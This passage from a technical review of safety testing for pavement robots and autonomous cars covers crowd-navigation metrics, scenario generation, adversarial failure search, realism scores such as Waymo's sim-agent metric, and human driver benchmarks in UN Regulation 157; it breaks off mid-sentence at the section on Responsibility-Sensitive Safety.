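A 50-kilogram robot travelling at 1 m/s that stops over 5 centimetres of padding and flesh pushes with 500 newtons, or 125 newtons at half the speed. ISO/TS 15066, an international specification for industrial robots that work beside people, permits about 280 newtons for a brief blow to the chest and half that for steady pressure. These limits are based on the force at which adults begin to feel pain, so they are a poor guide for toddlers. ISO 13482, the safety standard for personal care robots, requires makers to assess hazards such as contact with people and to reduce the risks, but it doesn't specify a crowd that the robot must get through.

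Most crowd simulations count contacts and ignore force. Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2023), in *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*, recommend a set of measures that includes these:

| Concern | Measure |
|---|---|
| Contact | Number of collisions with people |
| Near misses | Smallest time-to-collision during the trip |
| Personal space | Smallest distance to a person, or the share of the trip spent closer than a set distance such as 0.5 metres |
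| Freezing | Time spent at or near a standstill, or the number of times the robot stops getting closer to its goal |
| Delay to others | Time that the people around the robot take to reach their own goals |

In *Failing Gracefully*, Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026) make a simulated household robot's sensors and motors fail on purpose. They combine the probability that the failing robot hits something with the severity of the result, whereas a simple collision count treats a brushed elbow the same as a blow that knocks someone over.

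None of the measures in the table covers tripping. Many crowd simulators cannot simulate it because they represent people and robots as flat discs.

A robot can endanger people by blocking their way, even without touching them. In 2019 a wheelchair user in Pittsburgh reported that a delivery robot had stopped on the kerb ramp she needed, leaving her in the road. Tan and colleagues measured a milder harm, the delay to each pedestrian, by running each encounter with and without the robot and comparing the walking times. They tested three ways of steering, in 7,488 runs with a robot.

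| Outcome | Swerves late | Pulls aside and waits | ORCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot reaches its goal | 90.3% | 81.5% | 87.8% |
| Robot collides with a pedestrian | 2.6% | 5.4% | 2.1% |
| Robot runs out of time | 7.0% | 13.0% | 3.1% |
| Average delay to pedestrians | 1.25 s | 1.06 s | 0.65 s |
| Average delay in the worst tenth | 5.13 s | 4.42 s | 2.80 s |

The robot that pulled aside had the most collisions with pedestrians. The ORCA robot probably did well partly because ORCA also steered the pedestrians, so they did their half of the avoiding. The ORCA robot hit walls or other fixed objects in about 7% of runs.

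Stopping can also be unsafe in a crowd. In *TASC* (2026), a simulated service robot among ten people collided with a pedestrian in 17.4% of runs. In most of these collisions, a pedestrian walked into a robot they had already seen. A rule that halted the robot whenever the smallest time-to-collision fell below two seconds raised the collision rate to 30.9%, because people walked into the stationary robot. The simulated pedestrians gave way only weakly, so real people might avoid more of these collisions, but the experiment shows why tests should measure freezing as well as collisions.

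### Scenario cards

Many robot tests come from a catalogue of everyday encounters. To let different laboratories test the same encounter, Francis and colleagues propose writing each one on a scenario card with three parts. The card for a frontal approach reads roughly like this:

- **Metadata:** the name, a one-line description and the research purpose.
- **Definition:** a space wide enough for two to pass, a robot crossing it one way and a person crossing it the other way.
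- **Usage guide:** success means that the robot arrives without a collision. Quality means comfort and politeness. The robot fails if it hits the person or runs out of time.

The definition is deliberately loose. Francis and colleagues want an encounter recorded as a frontal approach even if the pedestrian trips and the robot helps them up. A card is therefore close to what Menzel and colleagues call a functional scenario, and someone still has to choose the speeds, distances and corridor width before a simulator can run it.

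The 17 example cards include blind corners, narrow doorways and a hospital robot rushing medicine to a doctor. The people in these scenarios walk, talk, mill about or take an object from the robot, but nobody runs, falls or interferes with it. *RESONATE* (2026), a set of encounters staged with real people, includes seven in which everyone treats the robot as another pedestrian and an eighth in which someone chases it and gets in its way.

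*SidewalkBench* tested nine camera-based navigation models on a catalogue of pedestrian scenarios, with 100 of each kind. The pedestrians begin their scripted behaviour when they reach a certain position relative to the robot, so the encounter happens even if the robot is slow. The table gives success rates for OpenPilot, which had the fewest failures on long routes, and the average for all nine models.

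| Situation | OpenPilot | Average |
|---|---|---|
| No pedestrians | 81.8% | 38.5% |
| Pedestrian overtakes from behind | 95.2% | 43.2% |
| Pedestrian stands in the way | 83.0% | 32.3% |
| Group in conversation | 48.2% | 17.2% |
| Queue | 35.0% | 12.3% |
| Pedestrian approaches from the side | 34.8% | 19.8% |
| Pedestrian approaches head-on | 16.4% | 17.4% |
| Pedestrians on a crosswalk | 0.0% | 3.8% |
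| Pedestrian gestures to the robot | 3.8% | 1.7% |

The averages are low partly because several models could barely follow an empty pavement. OpenPilot could follow one, so its score of 16.4% in head-on encounters is more informative. Another model, S2E, scored 43.8% in those encounters despite doing worse than OpenPilot on the empty pavement. On long routes, OpenPilot collided, left the pavement or froze 0.68 times per 100 metres. At that rate, a 2-kilometre delivery would need 13 to 14 human interventions.

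### SocRATES

Turning a card into a simulation takes a lot of manual work. *SocRATES* (Marpally, Goyal and Soh, 2024) uses a language model that can also read images to do most of it. The user marks the rooms and corridors on a map, describes the setting and the robot's task, and can add a rough idea of what should happen. In one example, a robot waits for a lift in a hospital. Two people get out, but a third stays inside because the robot startled them.

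The model first writes a detailed description, including how the robot should behave. It then chooses a path across the map for the robot and each person, and a program checks that each path is continuous. Next, the model writes a behaviour tree for each person, which is a set of rules such as "walk to the door, and if the robot gestures, wait". Finally, a simulator runs the scene. Because the robot's own software controls its speed, another program adjusts the pedestrians' timing so that they meet the robot at the right place.

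Marpally and colleagues checked by hand whether the scenes ran, suited the setting and matched the request.

| | SocRATES | Same model with simple prompts |
|---|---|---|
| User supplies a rough scenario | 73% | 30% |
| User supplies only the setting and task | 55% | 10% |

The team accepted the first usable answer each time, without corrections. Most failures came from wrong behaviour trees or unsuitable paths. Generating a scene took 43 seconds on average and cost less than 30 cents with GPT-4o. That model is now well out of date, so the success rates would probably be higher today. Five researchers from four institutions, including the team's own university, also tried the system. Four of them got the scene they wanted, and all five preferred the system to writing scenes by hand, though one would still write very specific scenarios by hand.

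The team then made videos of three navigation programs in four scenes and asked 40 people to rate each scene. In an office corridor, raters thought a standard planner was more socially intelligent than one designed to avoid groups. They preferred the group-avoiding planner in a warehouse, where the standard one drove straight through a group of workers. The generated warehouse scene had needed manual repair because the workers stood in an unnatural formation. Even with the system's help, a scene took about ten minutes to prepare.

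SocRATES generates the encounter a user asks for and does not search for one the robot will fail. *Vision Language Model-based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) is closer to an attack because it uses a similar kind of model to generate scenarios in which a robot violates its requirements. It measures collisions with people and time spent standing still.

### Turning up the difficulty

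Engineers can also make a single scene steadily harder. Stratton and colleagues did this to find out what makes a scenario complex. They call any feature that lowers a robot's performance a dimension of complexity. They varied four features separately, with 500 trials at each setting.

| Feature | Range, from easy to hard | Rank correlation with success |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd density | 0.05 to 0.35 people per square metre | −0.88 |
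| Pedestrian behaviour | All cooperative to nearly half inattentive | −0.78 |
| Corridor width | 4.5 to 1.5 metres | −0.64 |
| Direction of walking | Parallel to the robot, then crossing, then random | −0.52 |

A correlation of −1 would mean that success always fell as the setting became harder. Density and width have a natural order, but Stratton and colleagues had to guess the order for behaviour and direction. They guessed that a mix of people walking parallel to the robot and people crossing its path would be harder than crossing alone, but it was easier. The correlation of −0.52 for direction is therefore an unreliable estimate of how much direction matters.

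The result is a set of warnings rather than a single complexity score. It predicts that a robot tested in a sparse crowd will do much worse in a dense one, and that tests in a wide room will miss weaknesses that appear in a corridor. This matters in practice because half of the 40 earlier studies reviewed used fewer than one person per 10 square metres, and only four used more than one per 4 square metres. All of the evidence for the measure comes from simulation and concerns success rates, which may not correspond to injury rates.

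Pedestrians' speed can matter more than their density. In *SNAP* (2026), raising the number of pedestrians from 10 to 16 lowered a robot's success rate from 82.0% to 73.2%, but faster pedestrians caused much more trouble. The robot was about 1.5 metres long and its map extended only 2.5 metres from its centre in each direction, so someone approaching from the front first appeared about 1.75 metres from its front end. They would cover that distance in 2.2 seconds at 0.8 m/s, and a child running at 3 m/s would cover it in 0.6 seconds.

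*Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025) let a fifth of the pedestrians move at up to 2 m/s, and the success rates of six methods fell by 9% to 19%. When the same tests replaced ORCA pedestrians with social-force ones, every method improved, so an unfamiliar crowd isn't always harder to navigate.

Occlusion gets less attention than it deserves. A blind corner is one of the standard cards, and in one SocRATES scene people step suddenly out of an office. But Stratton et al. and Tan et al. give their simulated robots perfect knowledge of where nearby people are. Ten of the 40 reviewed studies used an overhead view, from which hardly anyone is hidden.

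### Unpredictable pedestrians

Chen and colleagues' learned method, which its developers call SARL, had no collisions in 500 tests with pedestrians who could not see the robot. Pohland, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Stranger Danger!*, tested it with less orderly people. To create them for training, they mixed noise into ORCA:

velocity = (1 − ρ) × ORCA velocity + ρ × random velocity

Each pedestrian has a fixed ρ. A pedestrian with ρ = 0 follows ORCA exactly. At ρ = 0.5, a pedestrian who prefers to walk at 1 m/s moves at half the ORCA velocity plus a random velocity that changes at every step and is typically about 0.5 m/s along each axis. Such a pedestrian may walk into the robot, and Pohland and colleagues did nothing to prevent this.

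A robot trained in this crowd from the start learned poorly, so training began with ordinary ORCA pedestrians and raised the largest possible ρ by 0.1 every 2,000 episodes, up to 0.5. A separate network was also added to estimate each person's ρ from their recent movement, and the reward now penalises the robot for coming within ρ + 0.2 metres of them. The original margin was 0.1 metres for everybody. The robot should now keep 0.2 metres from a predictable person and 0.7 metres from one with a ρ of 0.5.

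The main test used six crowd situations. People crossed a circle, crossed the robot's path at right angles, came towards it, moved away from it, walked to one random destination, or walked to a series of them. Each of the 100 trials had up to 20 pedestrians, and each pedestrian followed ORCA, the learned method CADRL or a straight line. The robot had not trained with pedestrians that used CADRL or walked in a straight line.

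| How the robot steers | Trials with a collision | Total collisions | Time in someone's personal space |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 31% | 156 | 31.4% |
| SARL | 26% | 153 | 17.0% |
| SARL trained with noisy pedestrians | 13% | 39 | 13.5% |
| The same, plus estimates of ρ | 20% | 84 | 13.1% |
| The same, plus the wider margin | 11% | 28 | 10.8% |

Pohland and colleagues report an 82% reduction in collisions, from 153 to 28. The share of trials with any collision fell by less, from 26% to 11%. In trials with a collision, SARL hit people about six times on average and the final version between two and three times, so part of the 82% reduction comes from fewer repeated collisions within a trial.

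Most of the improvement also came from the noisy crowd alone, since the difference between 13% and 11% is only two trials in 100. The other changes did more to preserve personal space and helped the robot avoid long detours in the hardest trials. A fixed margin was not a good substitute, because robots trained with margins wider than 0.1 metres often ran out of time.

In a small trial, a real robot kept further from people who stood still or stopped suddenly, behaviors that had not occurred in training. The team didn't test it with people who zigzag, because it processed images too slowly and its camera had a narrow view.

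### A map of failures

Noise produces odd behaviour at random, while an adversarial search looks for behaviour that makes the robot fail. As in adaptive stress testing, the search may keep returning the same failure. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2020) instead aims to map many different failures. The test case is a robot arm that a person steers towards a bottle with a joystick. The robot guesses which bottle the person wants and helps them reach it.

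Each scenario consists of the bottles' positions on a table and five sideways errors, of up to 5 centimetres each, in the path the simulated person tries to follow. The program, MAP-Elites, works like this:

1. Engineers choose measures that should vary, here the distance between the bottles and the size of the person's errors. They divide the possible values into a grid.
2. The program runs some random scenarios and files each in the cell that matches its two values. If two fall in the same cell, it keeps the one in which the robot took longer, up to a limit of 10 seconds.
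3. It picks a stored scenario at random, changes it slightly, runs it and files the result by the same rule.

Suppose a stored scenario took 6 seconds. If an altered version lands in the same cell and takes 9 seconds, it replaces the original. If it lands in an empty cell and takes 4 seconds, the program keeps both, because altering the milder one may produce a worse scenario in that part of the grid.

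Random sampling fills such a grid badly. Two bottles placed at random on the 25-by-20-centimetre area that Fontaine and Nikolaidis used will be more than 25 centimetres apart less than 1% of the time. MAP-Elites found diverse failures more effectively than either random sampling or an optimiser that looks for a single worst case. Some failures were unsurprising, such as the robot reaching for the wrong bottle when the person steered erratically. But the robot also failed with a nearly perfect user when the two bottles stood in front of it, one behind the other. The researchers traced the failures to details of the robot's software and reproduced some of them on a real arm.

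*Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2023) speeds up the search with a neural network that predicts how an encounter will end, so fewer scenarios need a full simulation. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (2024) uses the robot's confidence in the wrong goal as one of its measures. This separates failures caused by a wrong guess from failures where the robot guessed correctly but its arm reached its joint limits.

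These experiments involve one person and an arm fixed in place. Searches for difficult scenarios for mobile robots have focused more on obstacles. For example, *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025) evolves difficult obstacle courses for four-legged robots. MAP-Elites could also be applied to crowds. Density and walking speed would be natural axes for the grid, and each cell would hold the worst encounter found at that density and speed. The search would be much harder, though, because describing just 15 pedestrians by starting point, destination and speed takes 75 numbers.

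### Robots without crash records

People who write dangerous scenarios for cars can draw on police records of thousands of deaths, and Waymo's researchers could reconstruct the fatal crashes of a whole city. There seems to be no comparable public record for pavement robots, delivery robots or humanoids. Francis and colleagues took their scenarios mainly from research papers and a Google deployment. Pohland and colleagues modelled unpredictability with random noise, though they acknowledged that real people don't move that way.

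Some individual incidents become public. In 2016, a security robot at a shopping centre in Palo Alto, California, knocked down a 16-month-old boy and ran over his foot, according to his parents. Its maker, Knightscope, said the robot had swerved to avoid him and he had run into it. An engineer could build a scenario from this, but would have to guess the speeds, the distances and what the robot had detected. Investigators try to establish these details after a car crash.

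Without such records, nobody can say whether a robot is more likely to injure someone by hitting them, tripping them or forcing them into the road, so there is no sound basis for deciding which tests matter most. Importance sampling cannot be used either, because it needs the natural frequency of each event. There is also no human benchmark like the crash rate per mile, because nobody records how often people bump into one another on a pavement.

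Humanoids can also fall on people, a hazard that tests with discs leave out. A two-legged robot has to keep balancing, so cutting its power in an emergency may make it fall.

Companies that operate robots have their own recordings. OpenPilot, for instance, learned from about 1,000 hours of pavement driving by remotely steered robots. Even if nobody was hurt in that time, the record would only rule out injury rates above about three per 1,000 hours, by the same arithmetic as for road miles. At that rate, a robot that works eight hours a day could injure nearly nine people a year.

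## How realistic must a dangerous scenario be?

How realistic a dangerous scenario must be depends on what engineers want to learn from it and on which kind of realism they mean. For example, a simulated accident can show them that their robot turns into people who overtake it, even if nobody can say how often the accident would happen in reality because there are no injury records.

### Five kinds of realism

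The scene with the pedestrian behind the parked van can be realistic or unrealistic in five separate ways.

| Property | In the van example | Finding faults | Estimating a crash rate | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical possibility | The pedestrian moves no faster than a person can | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Plausible behaviour | People do step out from behind vans and freeze | Helpful | Needed | Needed |
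| True frequency | The right share of vans hide a pedestrian | Not needed | Needed | Roughly |
| Reaction to the system under test | The driver behind brakes when the car brakes | Needed if it affects the outcome | Needed | Needed if it affects the outcome |
| Sensor fidelity | The half-hidden pedestrian looks as the car's own camera would show them | Needed if the test includes perception | Needed, or a measured model of perception errors | Needed if the software learns from images |

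A dangerous scenario must be physically possible, whatever it is used for. If a simulated cyclist jumps two metres sideways between one frame and the next, a collision with that cyclist provides no evidence about how safely the car drives.

A dangerous scenario doesn't have to be likely, because an improbable one can still expose a real fault. In one of Liang and colleagues' PToP tests of Baidu's Apollo, two cars collided while changing lanes and a third drove into the wreck. Apollo stopped and stayed there, although the lane to its right was free. A driver who later rated a video of a similar collision wrote, "I don't think this would happen in the real world". But software that cannot get around this wreck may also get stuck behind a more ordinary one, so the fault is worth fixing even if such pile-ups are rare.

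A crash-rate estimate has to account for how likely each scenario is, because an event that happens once in 100,000 miles adds a thousand times as much to the rate as one that happens once in 100 million.

Realistic reactions matter whenever the outcome depends on what other people do next, as in the rear-end crashes that log replay produces. Log replay lacks what Rahmani and colleagues call "counterfactual validity under intervention", which means that the traffic should still behave sensibly when the software does something that nobody did in the recording.

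Unrealistic simulated sensor data can cause faults that would not occur on the road. In the PToP tests, the open-source program Autoware had more safety violations than Apollo on all four maps. Liang and colleagues suggest that Autoware sometimes failed to detect stationary or slow vehicles, and note that other researchers had already reported this problem with Autoware in the CARLA simulator. The crashes may come from a weakness in Autoware or from a mismatch between Autoware and CARLA's artificial sensor data, and more runs in CARLA would not show which explanation is correct.

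Plausible behaviour matters more in training than in searching for faults. An engineer can dismiss a failure that comes from an unrealistic scenario, but training adjusts the software to every scenario used, realistic or not.

### Comparisons with ordinary driving

The simplest measure of realism is the off-road rate, the share of simulated vehicles that leave the drivable area. Even recordings of real traffic have a rate above zero. Cornelisse, in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, checked 5,000 scenes from Waymo's public motion data and found an off-road event in 16.3% of the recorded paths and a collision in 4.2%. The recordings show ordinary driving, so the collisions are almost certainly labelling errors. Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, report an off-road rate of about 17% for the recordings and 32.5% for their own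 traffic model. A fair test therefore compares generated traffic with recordings of the same roads, using the same map and code.

The definition of realism also matters. When Lu and colleagues guided their simulated drivers to stay on the road, a score adjusted for each scene's difficulty improved by 0.61, but a direct measure of leaving the road became slightly worse.

Even an accurate off-road rate can mislead when the scenario is meant to be dangerous. Vehicles in real crashes often leave the road, so *RCG* (Stoler, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does not count going off-road against an attacker.

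Limits on acceleration have a similar problem. A limit taken from everyday driving removes emergency stops along with impossible movements, while a limit near the most that tyres can deliver removes only the impossible movements. People about to crash brake and swerve. Stoler and colleagues labelled the behaviour of 385 road users in surveillance videos of real crashes, and counted 163 cases of braking and 111 of swerving.

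Many papers compare whole distributions instead, often with the Wasserstein distance. This is the average amount by which one set of values has to move to become the other. For two equally long lists of single numbers, the calculation is to sort both lists, pair them off and average the differences. Suppose the hardest braking in four ordinary scenes is 0, 1, 1 and 2 m/s², and in four generated scenes it is 0, 1, 3 and 7 m/s². The distance is

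(0 + 0 + 2 + 5) / 4 = 1.75 m/s²

Now suppose that four real crashes had values of 0, 2, 3 and 7 m/s². The distance from the same generated scenes is

(0 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.25 m/s²

The generated braking looks realistic when compared with braking in crashes, but not in ordinary driving. Most papers compare it with ordinary driving because that is what the large datasets contain.

In Stoler and colleagues' results, real traffic scored worse when it was more dangerous. The acceleration distance was 0.032 for unaltered ordinary recordings and 0.050 for unaltered recordings that they had chosen for their higher risk. Three earlier attack generators scored 0.160, 0.291 and 0.617. Those gaps are large enough to suggest that some attackers do move oddly. The turning distance was between 0.134 and 0.138 for the ordinary recordings and every generator, so it barely distinguished them. Stoler and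 colleagues call these distances a rough proxy. The distances also ignore timing, so hard braking on an empty road counts the same as hard braking just in front of the vehicle under test.

A better measure of realism is the likelihood a learned traffic model assigns to a whole path in its context. But a model trained on ordinary trips assigns low probability to both absurd swerves and real panic swerves, so STRIVE relaxed its plausibility penalty for the attacker.

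### Waymo's realism score

The best-known measure of realistic traffic is the score used in the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. The latest edition was held in 2025. Waymo's *Challenges* page announces no formal contest for 2026, but the leaderboard remains open.

According to Waymo's *Sim Agents* page, each simulator entered receives about one second of recorded movement and generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds. For each road user and each feature, such as speed, a program builds a histogram from the 32 versions and looks up how likely the recorded value is. The score is a weighted average of these likelihoods. It therefore measures how well a simulator predicts recorded movement, but not how likely any single generated scenario is in reality.

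*Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* lists the weights:

| Group | Features | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | Speed, acceleration, turning speed and turning acceleration (0.05 each) | 0.20 |
| Interaction | Collision (0.25), distance to the nearest object (0.10), time-to-collision (0.10) | 0.45 |
| Map | Leaving the road (0.25), distance to the road edge (0.05), running a red light (0.05) | 0.35 |

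Collisions and leaving the road are yes-or-no features that each make up a quarter of the score. If a recorded car did not crash but its simulated counterpart crashes in 8 of the 32 versions, the likelihood of the recording is 24/32 = 0.75, and the car's score falls by 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.06. If the simulated car crashes in all 32, the score falls by 0.25.

Cornelisse confirmed this by experiment. Exact copies of recorded driving from scenes without labelling errors scored 0.82. Adding one collision to each of the 32 copies lowered the score to 0.57, but adding a collision at every time step of a single copy barely changed it. A generator that reliably causes crashes will lose these points for every vehicle involved, even if each crash is realistic.

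The score separates crude traffic from good traffic, but it distinguishes much less among the best models. In Lu and colleagues' comparison, vehicles that kept their speed and direction scored 0.40, the best model scored 0.79, and the recordings themselves scored 0.83. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports scores between 0.7814 and 0.7858 for eight leading models, and the winner had been trained with the score itself as a reward.

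A model can also score higher while driving worse. Cornelisse took human driving and deleted every collision and off-road event, including the false ones. The edited driving scored only 0.72, which would have placed it 35th of 36 on the leaderboard, because it no longer matched the errors in the recordings. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), the model with the highest score, 0.755, collided more often and completed fewer tasks than lower-scoring models. Cornelisse recommends measuring safety separately from resemblance to humans.

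The score is also a poor measure of how simulated traffic reacts to the car. Waymo requires entrants to keep the model of its own car separate from the model of the other traffic, so that engineers could in principle test a new release of the driving software against the same traffic model. But the score is based on how closely both models match the recording, so it doesn't measure how the traffic responds when the car behaves in a new way, as it usually does in a closed-loop test.

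### Room to react

In *AuthSim*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2025) judge authenticity by how much room an attacker leaves the vehicle under test. Their system divides the road ahead of that vehicle into three zones. In the danger zone, even instant braking at 4 m/s² cannot prevent a crash. In the boundary zone, braking works only if the vehicle reacts within 0.3 seconds. In the safety zone beyond it, gentler or later braking is enough.

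In the earlier cut-in, with the vehicle under test at 30 m/s and the other car at 22 m/s, the danger zone ends at

8² / (2 × 4) = 8 metres

For the boundary zone, AuthSim assumes that the vehicle under test first accelerates at 2 m/s² during the 0.3 seconds. This uses up about 2.5 metres and raises the difference in speed to 8.6 m/s, so the zone ends at about

2.5 + 8.6² / (2 × 4) ≈ 11.7 metres

The attacker learns by trial and error, with a reward that favours this narrow strip. The strip depends heavily on the braking limit. With hard braking at 7 m/s², the danger zone would end at 4.6 metres, so AuthSim treats as impossible to survive some attacks that a real car could survive.

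The team compared AuthSim with the Michigan group's 2021 importance-sampling method and with three attackers that learned from other rewards. Each method produced 1,000 tests on a simulated highway. The last two columns cover only crashes after a lane change. They give the average gap when the attacker touched the lane line and the average time from then until the crash.

| Method | Collisions | Vehicle under test ran into another | Gap at cut-in | Time to crash |
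|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan method | 192 | 116 | 5.73 m | 0.53 s |
| Reward from time-to-collision | 290 | 222 | 4.63 m | 0.49 s |
| Reward from time to brake | 256 | 162 | 5.57 m | 0.63 s |
| Reward from braking needed | 290 | 205 | 6.86 m | 0.59 s |
| AuthSim | 287 | 270 | 7.22 m | 0.75 s |

AuthSim's attackers left more room than the most aggressive of the other attackers and still caused about as many crashes. The 27% gain in time that the paper highlights is relative to the attacker with the second-largest gap. The gain over the attacker with the next-best time is about 19%.

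It is less clear whether this makes the scenarios authentic. An attacker rewarded for staying out of the danger zone will naturally leave a larger gap, and Yang and colleagues did not compare the gaps with those in real crashes. They considered using the true distribution of positions but judged the data too expensive to collect. Three-quarters of a second is also very little time. A car that takes half a second to react has a quarter of a second left to brake, and even hard braking would slow it by less than 2 m/s in that time. An alert driver, however, might notice the other car drifting before it reaches the line.

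### What viewers can judge

Some researchers instead ask people to judge how realistic the scenarios are. For ScenGE, Liu and colleagues showed 30 licensed drivers 40 videos in random order, five for each of the eight basic situations. The drivers rated plausibility and danger on five-point scales, and the 1,200 responses averaged 4.765 for plausibility and 4.934 for danger.

These averages are so close to the maximum that they carry little information. At least 76% of the plausibility ratings, which averaged 4.765, and at least 93% of the danger ratings must have been fives. Liu and colleagues do not mention showing the drivers real crashes or scenarios from rival methods. Without such clips for comparison, we can't tell whether the drivers found ScenGE especially convincing or would have rated almost any simulated crash highly.

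Liang and colleagues recruited 30 experienced drivers through the website Prolific, showed them 12 randomly chosen videos of PToP's scenarios, and asked, "How realistic are the surrounding vehicles' trajectories in this video?" The answers ran from "very unrealistic" to "very realistic". The median rating was above neutral for every video, but the mean was below neutral for one. The raters' agreement was 0.714, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

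The lower marks and the complaints make this study more informative. One rater objected that the cars in a video "were constantly changing lanes", so the developers know what to fix. However, raters had to explain any mark below neutral, and some may have chosen "neutral" to avoid the extra work. This study had no real clips for comparison either.

Viewers can notice a car that slides sideways, or a driver who manoeuvres for no conceivable reason. They are poor judges of frequency, since most people have seen few crashes and nobody has seen enough to tell a one-in-a-million event from a one-in-a-billion one. They also cannot tell from a video whether a lidar scan is accurate, or whether the other cars would have reacted properly if the software had braked earlier. High agreement among raters shows only that they share an impression. Researchers could test realism better by mixing generated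 scenes with reconstructions of real crashes, drawn in the same style, and asking people to tell them apart.

### From the simulator to the track

The most direct way to check a simulated failure is to stage it with a real car. A useful comparison needs both the share of simulated failures that recur on the track and the share of simulated passes that the car also passes there. If only the first were measured, the simulator would look perfect whenever the car failed every track test.

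Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) compared simulated and real tests in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. They described pedestrian crossings in Scenic, ran many versions in a simulator, and staged a few of the safe and unsafe ones with a real car at a test site in California. Most of the simulated failures happened again with the real car, but many did not. Simulated passes were more likely to be repeated.

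Simulated and real runs will inevitably disagree sometimes if the only outcome recorded is whether there was a collision. A car at 10 m/s covers half a metre in a twentieth of a second, so a small delay in the brakes or in the dummy's start can turn a near miss into a hit. Comparing the smallest distance or time-to-collision in each pair of runs would show how wrong the simulator was.

ScenGE's closed-road trials do not provide either number. The car failed in 11 of 15 runs with a hidden pedestrian, which is striking because the team had limited its speed for safety. With so few runs, though, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 92%. Liu and colleagues also do not say that the car ran any of the software they had tested in simulation, and they report no milder encounters for comparison, so the trials don't show that the simulator predicted the failures.

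In the Michigan track tests, the vehicle under test has real brakes, steering and tyres, so its movements are physically possible. The tests do not ensure that the virtual drivers behave plausibly or that the sensor data are realistic.

### Strict and loose filters

A strict realism filter reduces the number of failures that generated scenarios cause. SaFeR's attacker, for example, caused far fewer collisions when it could choose only among its 10 most probable moves instead of 20. Stoler and colleagues made two existing generators choose attackers that resembled drivers in real crashes. The driving programs then completed about 39% of the scenarios from each generator, up from 33% and 32%. Some of the lost failures were probably worthless, but nobody checked which ones.

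Loose filters waste effort. In the AuthSim comparison, another vehicle ran into the vehicle under test in 76 of the Michigan method's 192 collisions. An engineer looking for planning faults might have to watch all 76 and learn very little. Deleting them from a risk estimate would be a mistake, though, because people do run into driverless cars.

Engineers looking for faults don't need a sharp cut-off for realism, as long as the scenarios are physically possible. They can rank the remaining failures by plausibility, study the most plausible first, and set the strange ones aside until several show a pattern, such as the car getting stuck behind a wreck.

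There is no such second look during training. Stoler and colleagues illustrate the risk with two of their unaltered higher-risk recordings. In one, a driving program that had trained against harsher attackers swerved away from a merging car and hit another vehicle. In the other, it took a left turn so wide that it went off the road. A program that had trained against their crash-based attackers got through both. These are two selected examples, but they show how software can learn to guard against a kind of driver it will rarely meet and become more dangerous around real drivers as a result.

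## When does a simulated crash count against the machine?

A realistic crash in a simulator is evidence of a fault in the software only if the software could have done better and could fairly have been expected to. STRIVE checks the first condition by searching for a way to avoid the crash. Judging the second requires a standard of comparison, usually a model of a careful human driver, and whether the same crash counts as a fail can depend on which model is used.

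### One cut-in at three distances

In the earlier cut-in, a car doing 22 m/s moves in ahead of the vehicle under test, which is doing 30 m/s and brakes at 7 m/s². Software that took half a second to react needed a gap of 8.6 metres. With a reaction time of t seconds, the gap needed is about

8t + 4.6 metres

An instant reaction therefore needs 4.6 metres. A careful human needs 13.8 metres, based on the 1.15-second reaction time in the UN rules described below.

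| Gap at the cut-in | Could any braking prevent the crash? | Could the careful human prevent it? | Who is probably at fault in law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | No | No | The other driver |
| 10 m | Yes | No | The other driver |
| 15 m | Yes | Yes, just | The other driver |

The last column is the same throughout because a driver who changes lanes generally has to make sure there is room. Legal fault is therefore a poor guide to what needs fixing. Software that crashes from 15 metres has a serious weakness, even if a court would blame the other driver every time.

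The 10-metre case is the contentious one because a machine can avoid the crash but a careful human can't. An engineer would want to fix the machine, while a regulator who asks only for human-level driving might let it pass.

Even the 4-metre crash may not be excusable. If the speed limit was 25 m/s, the vehicle under test should have been closing at 3 m/s instead of 8, and software with a half-second reaction would have needed only about 2.1 metres to avoid the crash. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) distinguish conflict avoidance, which means staying out of such a situation, from collision avoidance, which means getting out of it. Most standards of comparison measure only collision avoidance.

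### The careful driver in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2021, covers systems that drive a car in its lane on a motorway while the person behind the wheel does something else. It contains two driver models for three kinds of event: another car cuts in, the car ahead brakes, or the car ahead changes lane and reveals an obstacle. According to *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, the models separate preventable crashes, which the system has to avoid, from unpreventable ones, where it can only reduce the severity.

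The simpler model treats the driver's response as a fixed sequence of timed steps. The driver notices the other car once it has drifted 37.5 centimetres from the middle of its lane, takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². In the cut-in above, the gap shrinks by 9.2 metres before this driver brakes, by 4.3 metres while the braking builds up and by 2.2 metres after that, a total of 15.7 metres. With a starting gap of 15 metres, this driver would therefore hit the other car at a closing speed of about 3 m/s. The table above assumed full braking at once, which was enough by itself to make the crash preventable.

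*Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* compared both models with real drivers in 38 near-crashes from an American study of everyday driving, and found that the models behaved rather differently from the drivers. One model generally braked later and crashed in three of the events, so a regulator who relied on it would have excused a machine for three crashes that ordinary drivers had avoided. The comparison slightly favors the drivers, because a near-crash is by definition an event in which the driver avoided a crash.

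### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, took a different approach in 2017. Their Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, is the set of rules that Corso and colleagues used to assign blame in their stress tests. It doesn't predict what a human would do. For one car following another, its safe distance is

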